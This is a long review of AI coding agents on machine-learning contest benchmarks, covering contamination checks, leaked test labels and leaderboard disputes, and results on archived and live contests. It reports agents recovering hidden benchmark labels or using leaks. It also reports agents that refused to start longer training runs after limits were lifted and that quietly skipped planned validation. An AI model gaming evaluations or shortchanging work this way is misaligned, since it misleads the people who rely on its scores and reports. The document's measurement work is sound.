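For the second test, the team rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand to make the contests harder to recognise. They removed the contest's name and every mention of Kaggle, and cut text that the agent didn't need. GPT-4o, running in AIDE, won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is

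√(1.0² + 0.6²) = 1.2

percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore allows for a true drop of up to about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's score. The test makes it unlikely that GPT-4o won most of its medals by recognising contests from their descriptions, but it can't exclude a smaller effect. It also leaves the data unchanged, and a model might recognise a contest from that.

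Chan and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to search the logs of medal-winning attempts for signs of cheating: whether the agent had written its predictions by hand, called another language model for help, or tried to access forbidden material. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning attempts for handwritten predictions, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm.

The team also used the plagiarism detector Dolos to compare submitted code with the top 50 public notebooks from each contest. Dolos ignores variable names, breaks each program into overlapping sequences of 23 tokens, and measures how many sequences two programs share. No submission exceeded the 60% similarity threshold for review.

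The familiarity and rewriting tests cover only GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about future models. Later models have trained on newer data, which may include more solutions and discussions of MLE-bench itself. Outsiders can't easily repeat the familiarity test on most commercial models because it requires the model's probability for every token in a text the tester supplies.

Brilliantov and colleagues ran a newer check on code that Malena wrote. They collected 1,350 human solutions to their 30 contests and changed how Dolos scores similarity. By default, Dolos divides the shared code by the total code in both files, so it can miss a short program copied from a long notebook. If an agent copied all of a 300-token script from a 6,000-token notebook, the default similarity would be only 5%. Brilliantov and colleagues instead measured the share of the smaller file that also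 appears in the larger one, which would be 100% in this example.

One audit made 924,750 comparisons between Malena's files and human solutions, using comparisons between different human solutions as the baseline. A pair counted as suspicious if both its overlap and its longest matching passage exceeded the 95th percentile for the human pairs, and none did. At the 99th percentile, Malena's overlap with human code was 2.0%, compared with 45.3% between human solutions. Kaggle entrants often build on one another's notebooks, so human code is a lenient baseline, but 2.0% is low even without that comparison.

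In a second comparison, limited this time to solutions to the same contest, the team used an embedding model, which can recognise similar code even when the exact tokens differ. Malena's solutions were typically slightly more similar to human solutions than human solutions were to each other, at 0.773 against 0.735 on one measure. But copied solutions should show up among the most similar pairs, and at the 99th percentile Malena's similarity was lower, at 0.919 against 0.968.

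Together, these results are good evidence that Malena did not copy whole solutions or long passages from the collection. They are much weaker evidence about whether it borrowed ideas. In a contest on diagnosing eye disease from retinal photos, Malena labelled the test images with its own predictions and trained on them as extra data, both with GLM 5.2 and with Kimi K3. This technique is popular on Kaggle, yet none of the other agents the team analysed used it in that contest. The two models could have learned it from general material about machine learning or from the winners' posts, and their code would look the same either way.

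Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that a model that had memorized the solutions should score almost as well in a single reply as in a session where it can run code. In their tests, running code helped a lot. This is evidence against complete memorization, but a model that had memorized only the winning approach would still need to run its code to get the details right.

Newer contests are another way to check for contamination, because models have had less chance to train on their solutions. None of the agents that Kulibaba and colleagues tested won a medal on the 11 contests from 2024 and 2025 in Kompete-bench. Their own agent, KompeteAI, did best, beating 14% of human entrants on these contests, compared with 47.6% on the 15 older ones. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could the newer contests' large prizes, their entrants' access to modern tools, and the agent's inability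 to use outside datasets.

### Winning solutions that reach the agent during a run

An agent can find a contest's winning solution online during its attempt, even if its model never trained on that contest. For example, a web search for the best way to classify whale photos may return the winning team's account of the same contest, including its choice of model, image size and training tricks. The agent can then write and train its own program based on that account and earn a high score. The plagiarism detector won't flag the code, because it is new. Human entrants had no such help, because the winners' accounts appeared only after the contest ended.

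Stored knowledge can have the same effect. A library of advice drawn from competition sites, or an agent's own lessons from earlier contests, may contain the solution to the current contest or to a later edition that reused it.

Jin and colleagues reviewed how developers handle the risk that an agent will find a winning solution to a test contest. The developers of MLE-STAR and MARS don't report limiting web searches to material about other contests, and MLEvolve's developers don't report whether they removed the test contests from its library. ML-Master 2.0's developers excluded the test contests by name, but that still lets in later editions of the same contests. None of this proves that an agent found a winning solution, but readers can't rule it out from the published descriptions.

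Developers can block an agent from material about solutions to the contest it is working on. Kulibaba and colleagues did this with KompeteAI, including for solutions published after the contest, but let it take other ideas from Kaggle notebooks and research papers. When they removed all outside material, the share of human entrants it beat fell from 47.6% to 45.1% on the older contests and from 14% to 11.6% on the newer ones. If the restriction worked, the outside material it was allowed to use helped only a little, though a winning solution to the same contest would probably help far more.

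MLE-bench's rules ban viewing other people's solutions, but it's unclear whether the ban covers general advice that a developer has drawn from many winning solutions, possibly including one from the competition being tested. Chan and colleagues do ask developers to disclose whether an agent had internet access and whether its prompts included complete or partial solutions.

### The dispute over leaderboard entries

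Critics raised these practices as a fairness problem for OpenAI's leaderboard, where Famou-Agent's alleged use of test scores was also in dispute.

OpenAI's leaderboard has a "Known Leakage" column, which OpenAI marks when developers say that their agent used leaked test labels. By February 2026 it had marked two entries, Disarray and LoongFlow, which had the two highest medal rates on the leaderboard. Without them, MLEvolve and PiEvolve tie for first place.

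The leaks on OpenAI's list of known problems can't account for all of Disarray's lead. On average it won about 12 more medals per run than MLEvolve:

| Complexity level | Disarray's extra medals per run | Contests with listed leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3 | 1 |
| Medium | 5.7 | 2 |
| High | 4.3 | 1 |
| All | 12.3 | 4 |

Even if Disarray won all four of these contests because of the leaks and MLEvolve won none, eight medals of Disarray's lead would remain unexplained. Disarray's four backbone models may have made it a better agent, and it had twice as much time as MLEvolve. It may also have used leaks that are not on the list. Its score is therefore not a fair measure of its ability, though it doesn't prove that Disarray lacks that ability.

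The column relies on developers to report leakage themselves, so an unmarked entry may still involve leakage. The policy also puts honest developers at a disadvantage, since they get a mark that less candid ones can avoid. Some developers may not know that their agent used a leak, because a training script can pick up something like the pizza field automatically.

Jin and colleagues cite the fairness complaints as one reason OpenAI paused new submissions in April 2026. OpenAI plans to archive the current leaderboard and replace it after repairing the faulty contests. The pause keeps further disputed entries off the leaderboard, but developers still decide what to disclose and which rivals to include in their own papers.

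### Two reviews of agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed MLE-bench and nine other benchmarks in July 2025 in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The three parts of their checklist cover whether an agent needs the intended skill to complete the tasks, whether a passing grade shows that it completed them, and how openly the developers report weaknesses. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in the first part, seven had flaws in the second, and all ten fell short in the third.

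Zhu and colleagues described newly discovered faults in other benchmarks, but not in MLE-bench. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, for example, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work.

A review of this kind can easily miss faults like those in the pizza and speech contests, because one column in one dataset can reveal the answers even when the general setup and the grading code are sound. People are more likely to find such faults when they work on a contest in detail, as Brilliantov and colleagues did while preparing their comparison.

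*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found that agents could recover MLE-bench's hidden labels. Checking whether the agents on the leaderboard did so would require their full logs and code, much of which isn't public.

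## Results on competitions from other platforms and fields

Developers have had two years to adjust their agents to MLE-bench's 75 contests, and many of those contests are old enough that their solutions may be in the models' training data. Results on other contests can show whether agents' high medal rates extend beyond the benchmark.

Nie and colleagues ran one simple agent on both MLE-bench Lite and their own hard group of newer Kaggle contests. With GPT-5.1 set to high reasoning effort, the agent won medals in 22.7% of the Lite contests but only 4.8% of the newer ones. It beat the median human in 45.5% of the Lite contests and 14.3% of the newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its medal rate on Lite was the same, but it won no medals in the newer contests. The medal counts are small, since GPT-5.1's medal rates match 5 medals in 22 Lite contests and 2 in 42 newer ones.

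The agent still produced valid submissions in 85.7% of the newer contests, compared with 90.9% of those in Lite, so most of the drop came from weaker predictions. Nie and colleagues observed that agents often stopped at the first solution that worked. Some submitted a median instead of training a model on the images.

This was a general data-science agent, so tuning to MLE-bench probably didn't cause the drop. Lite contains the benchmark's easiest contests, and the models' training data may cover older contests better. The newer contests also use Kaggle's real leaderboards, where Kulibaba and colleagues found that agents won fewer medals. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the drop.

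### Three past contests on DrivenData

DrivenData tested the coding agents Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.5) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex) on its own past contests. Each had 24 hours, a mid-range consumer GPU, the data, the contest documents and the starter notebook that DrivenData gives every entrant. Staff told an agent to continue when it stopped but gave it no advice on data science. The agents had no other restrictions, so they may have been able to look up other people's solutions.

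Clark reports on three contests. In Conser-vision, entrants identify animals in photos from wildlife cameras. In Flu Shot Learning, they use a table of data to predict who got flu vaccines. In Goodnight Moon, they score recordings of young children doing literacy exercises. The first two are practice contests, while the third offered prizes.

"Progress to first" runs from 0% for the starter solution to 100% for the winning entry. The last two columns give the best submission that each agent produced, whether or not it chose that one as its final submission:

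| Contest and agent | Final rank (percentile) | Progress to first | Best rank (percentile) | Progress to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conser-vision, Claude | 51 of 573 (91st) | 45% | 20 (96th) | 60% |
| Conser-vision, Codex | 20 of 573 (96th) | 62% | 11 (98th) | 75% |
| Flu Shot Learning, Claude | 251 of 2,277 (89th) | 93% | 251 (89th) | 93% |
| Flu Shot Learning, Codex | 297 of 2,277 (87th) | 92% | 297 (87th) | 92% |
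| Goodnight Moon, Claude | 33 of 37 (13th) | −25% | 19 (51st) | 42% |
| Goodnight Moon, Codex | 19 of 37 (51st) | 46% | 12 (70th) | 52% |

Under Kaggle's medal rules, only the two final submissions in Conser-vision would have won medals. Claude's would have won bronze, although it made less than half of the progress to first place. In the flu contest, both agents made more than 90% of the progress to first place but would not have won medals because they finished outside the top 10%.

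The flu contest was easier for the agents partly because chance limits how well anyone can predict whether a person gets vaccinated. The leading scores are close together, so a competent standard model scores nearly as well as the winner. Building such a model doesn't always require a language model. In 16 Kaggle contests, Tan and colleagues found that AutoGluon, a library that trains and combines standard models automatically, beat 57.9% of human entries on average, compared with 57.6% for AIDE and 71.1% for their own agent.

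In the audio contest, the winner was much further ahead of what the agents could do. The prize may also have attracted a stronger field, with fewer of the casual entrants who fill the bottom of a practice leaderboard. Claude hurt its own result by submitting a model that did worse than the starter solution, although it had already produced one that would have finished 19th. Claude's progress in the flu and audio contests differed by 118 percentage points. Choosing its best submission would have cut that gap to 51 points.

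Both agents often wouldn't start a training run longer than 15 minutes, even after staff removed the time limits in the software. Some leading human entries in DrivenData's contests train for days. Avoiding long runs probably matters less for small tabular datasets than for audio, where good models tend to be large. Codex produced 62 submissions for Goodnight Moon and still had hours left. Agents also tended to give up after a couple of attempts unless the prompt named a score to beat, and an impossible score worked as well as a realistic one.

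The short runs may also have contributed to overfitting, which Clark found was worse than in DrivenData's earlier tests. In the wildlife contest, Claude planned to check its models on five splits of the training data but used only one. Clark suspects it was avoiding the extra training time.

When DrivenData had Codex work on the audio contest for nine days, the agent's best submission rose from 12th to 7th place, and its progress toward first place increased from 52% to 66%. The extra time clearly helped, though these figures exclude the selection gap.

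These results are a sample from a larger set of trials, and Clark warns that one session might produce a top-2% submission and another a top-50% one. DrivenData also tested Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Pro but left it out of the tables because it did much worse. The same model won medals in more than 60% of MLE-bench attempts with some specialised scaffolds, so a good score with one of those is weak evidence of how the model will do in a less developed scaffold.

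### Medical imaging challenges in ReX-MLE

In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) rebuilt 20 tasks from 10 medical imaging competitions on the Grand Challenge platform. The tasks include outlining stroke damage in brain scans, finding and numbering diseased teeth in X-rays, and improving images from a handheld ultrasound device. For all but one task, agents had to submit separate prediction files, such as three-dimensional outlines, and not just a table.

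The team tested AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent with GPT-5, giving them 24 hours per task on H100 GPUs. Of the 60 attempts, 32 scored in the 0th percentile and 3 produced no valid submission. Counting failures as 0, AIDE had an average percentile of 9.1, ML-Master 4.5 and R&D-Agent 12.2.

These percentiles are much harsher than Kaggle's because they include only the top ten human scores in each competition, or fewer if ten weren't available. An agent in the 0th percentile did worse than all of those leaders but may have beaten many other entrants. Kenia and colleagues also average an agent's ranks over several metrics, which can produce strange results. One metric, Dice, measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). In a longer test on stroke damage, R&D-Agent reached the 25th percentile with a Dice score of 0.04, while ML-Master scored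 0.36 and was in the 0th.

The raw scores show that many attempts failed completely. In a task on outlining blood vessels, no agent scored above 0.02, compared with a human reference score of 0.92. In two tasks on pathology slides, every valid submission scored 0.00.

Kenia and colleagues attribute the failures to both missing knowledge and poor engineering:

- The agents handled large slides and three-dimensional scans badly, and often overlooked nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures itself for medical segmentation, which means outlining structures in images.
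- They rarely combined models, improved their training data with altered copies, or used outside data.
- They typically used only 10% to 20% of the GPU's memory, and most ran one experiment at a time.

The same weaknesses appear within MLE-bench. Kenia and colleagues ran the three agents on 11 of its medical contests, and the agents matched the human gold standard only in detecting cancer in small tissue images. An agent's average medal rate over 75 contests can therefore hide a field in which it rarely succeeds.

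For ten of those contests, the team also gave the three agents the winner's written account of the method. Across the 30 comparisons, scores improved in 9, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in 5. This is strong evidence that these agents couldn't carry out a good plan even when they had one. It also suggests that contamination with winning write-ups would have helped them little in this field.

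On four tasks, extending the time limit from 24 to 72 hours lowered AIDE's average percentile from about 17 to 6, but raised ML-Master's from 0 to 15 and R&D-Agent's from 25 to 33. With so few tasks, much of these changes could be noise.

### Research contests in MLRC-Bench

For *MLRC-Bench*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) chose seven contests that called for new methods. The contests come from machine learning conferences and workshops and date from 2022 to 2024. In most Kaggle contests, by contrast, an agent can do well by carefully applying known methods.

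An agent started with working code for a baseline method and wrote a better one. It could test its ideas on development data, and its best version there went to a hidden test. Most trials had a limit of 50 steps and five hours, with twice as much for rainfall prediction. Scores work like progress to first, with the baseline at 0% and the top human entry at 100%. These are the best results from eight trials with the MLAB scaffold:

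| Contest | Gemini-exp-1206 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rainfall from satellite data | 43.1% | 14.6% | 47.5% |
| Recovering the hidden triggers of a sabotaged language model | 12.9% | 39.9% | 10.4% |
| Making a model forget chosen training data | 5.6% | −94.7% | −18.0% |
| Merging language models | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Recommending a shopper's next product | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
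| Locating actions in video | −0.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Learning new image classes from few examples | −1.1% | −4.9% | −4.9% |
| Average | 9.3% | −5.2% | 5.4% |

Gemini had the highest average of the five models tested, at 9.3%, but most of that came from the rainfall prediction contest. Without it, Gemini's average would be 3.7%. Claude came last because of one very bad result. On the other six contests, it did about as well as Gemini.

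The agents' best results may not reflect original research. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did well in the rainfall contest because similar solutions are easy to find online. The baseline in the contest on hidden triggers was easy to beat because it was close to random guessing.

Results for newer agents are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues planned to keep adding contests to *MLRC-Bench*, but Jin and colleagues still counted seven in October 2026. The full set is also awkward to rerun, because someone must submit a notebook to Kaggle by hand for the machine unlearning test, according to the instructions for a UK government version of the benchmark.

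### Older models, missing expertise or too little computing power

ReX-MLE offers the best evidence on this question because a second team tested it again with newer models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, present AMID, a group of coding agents with medical imaging tools and a reviewer that checks their work. On three tasks, they also gave the original scaffolds GPT-5.5, which allows a comparison with the earlier GPT-5 results:

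| Scaffold and model | Diseased teeth (average precision) | Pathology tissue (Dice) | Brain vessel connections (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 0.09 to 0.08 | Failed to 0.39 | 0.33 to failed |
| ML-Master, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 0.08 to 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 0.09 to 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.09 |
| AMID, GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
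| AMID, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Human reference | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

On the tissue task, the newer model accounted for most of the difference. It didn't help on the teeth task, where AMID adapted an existing object detector and added rules about the order of teeth in the jaw. Kenia and colleagues based their conclusion that the choice of model mattered little on percentiles among leading entrants. In their own tests, however, switching from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised ML-Master's Dice score on stroke damage from 0.00 to 0.65.

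AMID beat the best earlier result on 19 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other. It matched or exceeded the human reference on four tasks, but was far behind it on classifying vessel connections and improving ultrasound images. The human comparisons are approximate, because the original test sets aren't public and the agents had to learn from part of the old training data. The experiment also didn't include a plain Codex session with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether AMID's design was necessary or a modern coding agent could have found the same tools alone.

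A lack of computing power can't explain most of the original failures, because AMID had the same 24 hours and a less powerful GPU, with 48 GB of memory instead of 80. Time may still have limited AMID on ultrasound images, where it rejected slow-learning methods in favour of one that looked better after a short run.

More recent models seem to need much less specialist help. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each in its developer's ordinary coding agent. The agents had up to eight hours and no GPU, and in the main test they couldn't use segmentation software or pretrained models. On nine tasks with two-dimensional images, their best programs averaged a Dice score of 0.602, compared with 0.605 for nnU-Net trained on a GPU. Most of the 13 tasks use data released after the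 models' training ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

On the four tasks with three-dimensional scans, their best neural networks reached only 85% of nnU-Net's score, while programs without neural networks reached 88%. One would expect this if the lack of a GPU was the main limit, since nnU-Net needed a median of 27 GPU hours for these tasks. However, Cao and colleagues have no human leaderboard, and matching a standard tool is easier than winning a contest in which everyone else can use it.

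The low scores on MLRC-Bench are harder to interpret. They come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, in the weakest of the scaffolds that Chan and colleagues tried on MLE-bench, so an agent of that kind would probably have done badly on almost any difficult contest. GPT-4o averaged 3.5% when given ideas from leading human entries and 5.4% without them. Gemini fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code. In DrivenData's later tests, agents recovered from errors well enough to produce a working submission almost every time, so a current agent would probably close more of the gap in MLRC-Bench. But better debugging alone wouldn't give it the new methods that these contests were meant to require.

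## Agents in live competitions and what archived ones leave out

Every contest in the tests so far had ended before the agent started, so the agent was compared with a fixed list of scores. A few developers have also entered agents in live contests, while people were still competing. Live results are much rarer than archived ones, and some come from agents that worked alone while others come from agents that an expert guided.

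### Which way each difference pushes the result

This table compares a typical MLE-bench attempt with a live Kaggle entry. The last column shows how each difference likely affects the agent's archived rank relative to the rank it would get live.

| | Archived attempt | Live entry | Archived rank is likely to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and software | Newer than the human entrants had | Same as rivals have | Better |
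| Winning solutions | Possibly in the backbone model's training data | Not yet published | Better |
| Rivals | Fixed scores, mostly from before AI agents | People who keep improving, often with agents | Better |
| Test set | Usually reconstructed | Original | Probably better |
| Time | Usually 24 hours | Weeks or months | Worse |
| Hardware | Often one GPU | Whatever the entrant can get | Usually worse |
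| Public leaderboard score | None | Often up to five a day | Worse |
| Notebooks and forum | Off limits | Open to all entrants | Worse |
| Final submissions | One | Usually two | Worse |
| Teammates | None | Usually up to four | Slightly worse |

*Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* offers a rare estimate of how much newer software matters. Its agent, Agent K, scored well enough for medals in 29 of 81 Kaggle contests. The developers, most of them at Huawei, then removed every submission that used a model released after the contest's deadline. That left 19 medals, so about a third of the original 29 depended on technology that the human entrants didn't have. This check covers only the predictive models. Agent K's backbone model, Qwen2.5-72B, could still draw on what people had learned about good methods since the contest.

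MLE-bench lets agents use tools that didn't exist when the competitions ran. *Cobra Agent*, from the South Korean start-up Dalpha, for example, describes an agent that could download pretrained models during its runs but couldn't search the web. Dalpha reports a medal rate of 79.1% on the full benchmark, among the highest so far.

The lack of a public leaderboard puts the agent at a disadvantage. A public score would reveal some bad choices, such as Claude's in the audio contest that Clark described, but it wouldn't close the whole selection gap because it covers only part of the test data.

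In old contests, the difference that matters most is probably newer software, while in recent ones that need days of training, it is probably the 24-hour limit.

### Giving agents the community's notebooks

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of one of these differences, the lack of shared work, in *CoMind*. Their test suite, MLE-Live, adds 15,733 notebooks and 12,951 forum discussions to the 75 MLE-bench contests. It includes only material that people posted before each contest's deadline, along with details such as votes and the posters' Kaggle titles. The cactus contest has 275 notebooks and 27 discussions, while seven contests have no notebooks.

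The team compared several agents on 20 Lite contests, all with OpenAI's o4-mini as the backbone model and a limit of five hours:

| Agent | Average share of human entrants beaten |
|---|---|
| AIDE, no shared material | 51.2% |
| AIDE, shown one popular notebook for each new draft | 46.9% |
| AIDE, choosing from popular notebooks and discussions | 51.0% |
| CoMind, the team's own agent | 66.8% |

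Notebooks did not help AIDE on average. They raised its score from 48% to between 67% and 69% on the four contests with tabular data, but lowered it from 61% to 34% or less on the three text-classification contests. With so few contests of each kind, these differences may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that an agent needs a good way to use other people's work. Li and colleagues noticed that many popular notebooks only combined the output of stronger solutions, which gives an agent little to learn from.

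CoMind is built around shared notebooks and discussions. One part rates them for novelty, feasibility, effectiveness and efficiency, and another proposes ideas. A coordinator turns the ideas into plans for up to four coding agents that work in parallel. A separate evaluator scores their programs against labels the coding agents can't see. In tests without the shared material, CoMind produced valid submissions less often and did worse on the other measures.

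MLE-Live is still easier than a live contest in one way, because from the first minute the agent can read everything the human community shared, including notebooks posted just before the deadline.

### Agent K's late entries

*Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* (2024) first described Agent K and based the claim in its title on a record of 6 gold, 3 silver and 7 bronze medals. But when rated against 5,856 human competitors, the agent ranked in the top 38%, which the paper compared to the level of a Kaggle Expert, two titles below Grandmaster.

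The later paper makes a more modest comparison. It gives Agent K a rating of 1,694, slightly above that of the median Master. That puts it in the top 18% of 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same contests. It also separates contests in which Kaggle awarded medals from those in which the developers applied the medal cutoffs themselves:

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
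| Kaggle awarded medals | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Kaggle awarded no medals | 5 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| All | 9 | 8 | 12 | 29 |

Contests without medals don't count towards the Grandmaster title, so Agent K would be one gold short of the required five even if Kaggle had accepted all its results. The 21 inferred medals include one from a house-price contest with 6,999 participants, which was meant for people taking a machine learning course. Many participants were presumably learners, so a high rank there is weaker evidence of skill than the same rank in a contest with a large prize.

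Agent K did not win the eight official medals in live contests. Its developers write that it "would earn" them, because most of the 81 contests, which date back to 2011, had closed before its backbone model, Qwen2.5, existed. Three of its four golds are for classifying galaxies, predicting which borrowers will get into financial trouble, and predicting which web pages will stay popular. Those three contests closed about a decade before Qwen2.5 came out. The developers describe the evaluation as direct competition with humans under the same conditions, but the human entrants had already finished and could not respond to the agent's scores.

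These late entries are still a better test than MLE-bench in some ways. Kaggle scored them on the original hidden test data, not on a reconstructed test set. Agent K could also use feedback from the public leaderboard to improve its solutions, as human entrants do. It had two days for contests with tabular data and four for the others, and it made two attempts at each. Its result was the best private leaderboard score among the submissions with the best public scores, up to the number the contest allowed entrants to nominate.

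Agent K's developers argue that it did not just repeat memorized solutions, citing two practice contests that ended after its backbone model's training cutoff. It beat more than 88% of participants in both. That is a strong result, but a medal in a contest with at least 1,000 teams requires beating 90%. The developers also acknowledge that Agent K hasn't attempted Kaggle's newer kinds of contest, such as designing agents or solving mathematical puzzles.

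### CoMind in eight open contests

Li and colleagues entered CoMind in eight contests while they were still open. As on MLE-bench, it ran on o4-mini with one A6000 GPU and a limit of 24 hours. The team then uploaded its predictions to Kaggle. The last column below applies Kaggle's medal cutoffs to each rank, although the first contest is a practice one that awards no medals:

| Contest | Rank | Teams | Top | Medal level |
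|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% | Silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% | Gold |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% | Bronze |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | 13.2% | Silver |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% | Silver |

On average, CoMind was ahead of 92.6% of entrants, or 91.6% without the practice contest. However, the team describes the contests as ongoing and gives no final standings, so these are almost certainly provisional ranks on the public leaderboard. Other entrants still had time to improve, more teams could join, and the private scores could change the rankings.

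CoMind's results on MLE-bench are a reason to doubt that it would have kept these positions. It won medals in 36.0% of the archived contests but was at medal level in all eight live ones. With a 36% chance in each live contest, it would reach medal level in all eight about once in 3,500 tries. Live contests would therefore have to be much easier for CoMind than archived ones, even though its rivals had modern tools. The most obvious explanation is that the other teams had not finished. Three of the eight contests had fewer than 170 teams, which may have helped because medal cutoffs are more lenient in smaller contests. CoMind also had restricted access to public datasets on MLE-bench, because those might contain the answers to a reconstructed test set.

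Much of CoMind's success came from its rivals' work. It improved on the best public notebook in five of the eight contests. It did not in Impostor Hunt, where entrants have to tell which of two texts is fake. CoMind placed in the top 2.5% of that contest, and anyone who copied the best public notebook would have done at least as well.

The dataset in that contest was so small that CoMind validated its programs on only 10 examples. Within seven hours it was getting all 10 right, and after that it couldn't use its validation score to tell good changes from bad ones. It had also tried training language models on the task, but these did worse than simple measures of how many words the texts shared.

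### Aiden in OpenAI's Parameter Golf

Parameter Golf, which OpenAI ran in the spring of 2026 partly to find people to hire, was closer to the work of an AI laboratory. Entrants trained a small language model on web text. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.22.

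The contest was more collaborative than most on Kaggle. Entrants published their code on GitHub, where anyone could build on it. OpenAI reproduced every entry in the main competition and accepted only those that had set a new record when submitted. Runpod, a cloud company that sponsored the contest with $1 million of computing time, says a new record had to beat the old one by a fixed margin. Entrants also had to repeat their runs to show that the gain was unlikely to be luck.

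Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, entered an agent called Aiden. It reads papers, other people's entries and its own logs, runs experiments, and publishes the results that pass its checks. In *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Jiang (2026), who runs Weco, reports that Aiden set 7 of the 47 accepted records, while the most successful human entrant set 3. Jiang also reports that Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments over 22 days on a single H100 machine. About 28% of its submissions set records, which implies that it submitted only about 25 results.

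Aiden set the most records but did not win. Its best score was 1.0645, according to the GitHub profile of dexhunter, the Weco engineer who built it. Runpod names codemath3000 as the winner, with a score of 1.0565. Aiden's best entry therefore covered about 95% of the distance from the baseline to the winning score. But that entry built on earlier ones, so the figure doesn't measure Aiden's own contribution.

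One record shows what Aiden added. Aiden started from a score of 1.0719 and tried gated attention, a technique from a paper about the Qwen models. The score improved to 1.0680, but the extra parameters pushed the file over the size limit. Aiden then stored the model's numbers less precisely to save space, which erased almost all of the gain and brought the score back to 1.0718. Meanwhile, another entrant had published a more efficient way to represent capital letters. Aiden combined this with its own changes, experimented for about five days, and reached 1.0655.

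Jiang traced the ideas behind Aiden's records and found that almost all came from people, either in papers or in the contest itself. Some came from entrants' notes about ideas they had found too difficult to implement. Aiden's strength was making these ideas work and testing them in combination. Other entrants then reused the results. By Jiang's count, at least ten of Aiden's submissions were each cited by at least ten others, compared with seven submissions cited seven times for the next entrant.

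OpenAI reports that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents, so the contest compared Aiden, an agent that Weco describes as autonomous, with people who mostly had agents of their own. Because Aiden submitted its work under its builder's account, outsiders can't easily tell how much help it had.

Agents also changed how ideas spread and how submissions were reviewed. Many of the more than 2,000 submissions were small changes to the leading entries, which spread good ideas quickly. But when an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied the invalid method. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many for its staff to inspect, so it built an automated reviewer to flag entries for them.

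Entrants in a live competition can also improve a great deal after someone takes an early lead. Runpod reports that the best score fell to 1.1228 within five days, a drop equal to about 60% of the improvement entrants eventually made. An agent that tied for first at that point and then stopped would have been far behind by the end. The same could have happened to CoMind in its eight contests.

The clearest live win by an agent was in a field close to machine learning. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that its ALE-Agent came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 human participants, using about $1,300 of computing. In these contests, entrants write programs that search for good solutions to a planning or scheduling problem. They don't have to train a model or guard against misleading validation data, so the win is little evidence of how well agents handle those parts of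 machine learning. It does show that an agent can win a contest whose solutions aren't already public.

### Experts who compete with agents

People have also done well with agents they guide. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes a first-place finish in Kaggle's March 2026 Playground contest, where entrants predicted which customers would leave a phone company. The winner used GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which together wrote more than 600,000 lines of code.

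The winner had the agents follow a method that Kaggle Grandmasters had developed. The agents explored the data, built simple models, improved the input variables, and saved every model's predictions, including those from failed experiments. They produced 850 models. The final entry used 150 of them, arranged in four layers, where models in later layers learned to combine the predictions of earlier ones.

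An agent under MLE-bench's usual limits would struggle to work at this scale. Even at ten minutes each, training 850 models one after another would take almost six days on one GPU. But the result doesn't show that the agents could have won alone, because the expert chose the overall method, contributed ideas and decided what to ask for next. The account also includes no results for either the agents or the expert working alone.

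It was also a Kaggle Playground contest, a type that Hugging Face describes as "for fun" and aimed at newcomers and people who want to practise. First place still means beating every other team, including any experts who entered. But Playground tasks are usually fairly simple, so the contest was a weak test of whether agents can cope with messy data or an unfamiliar problem.

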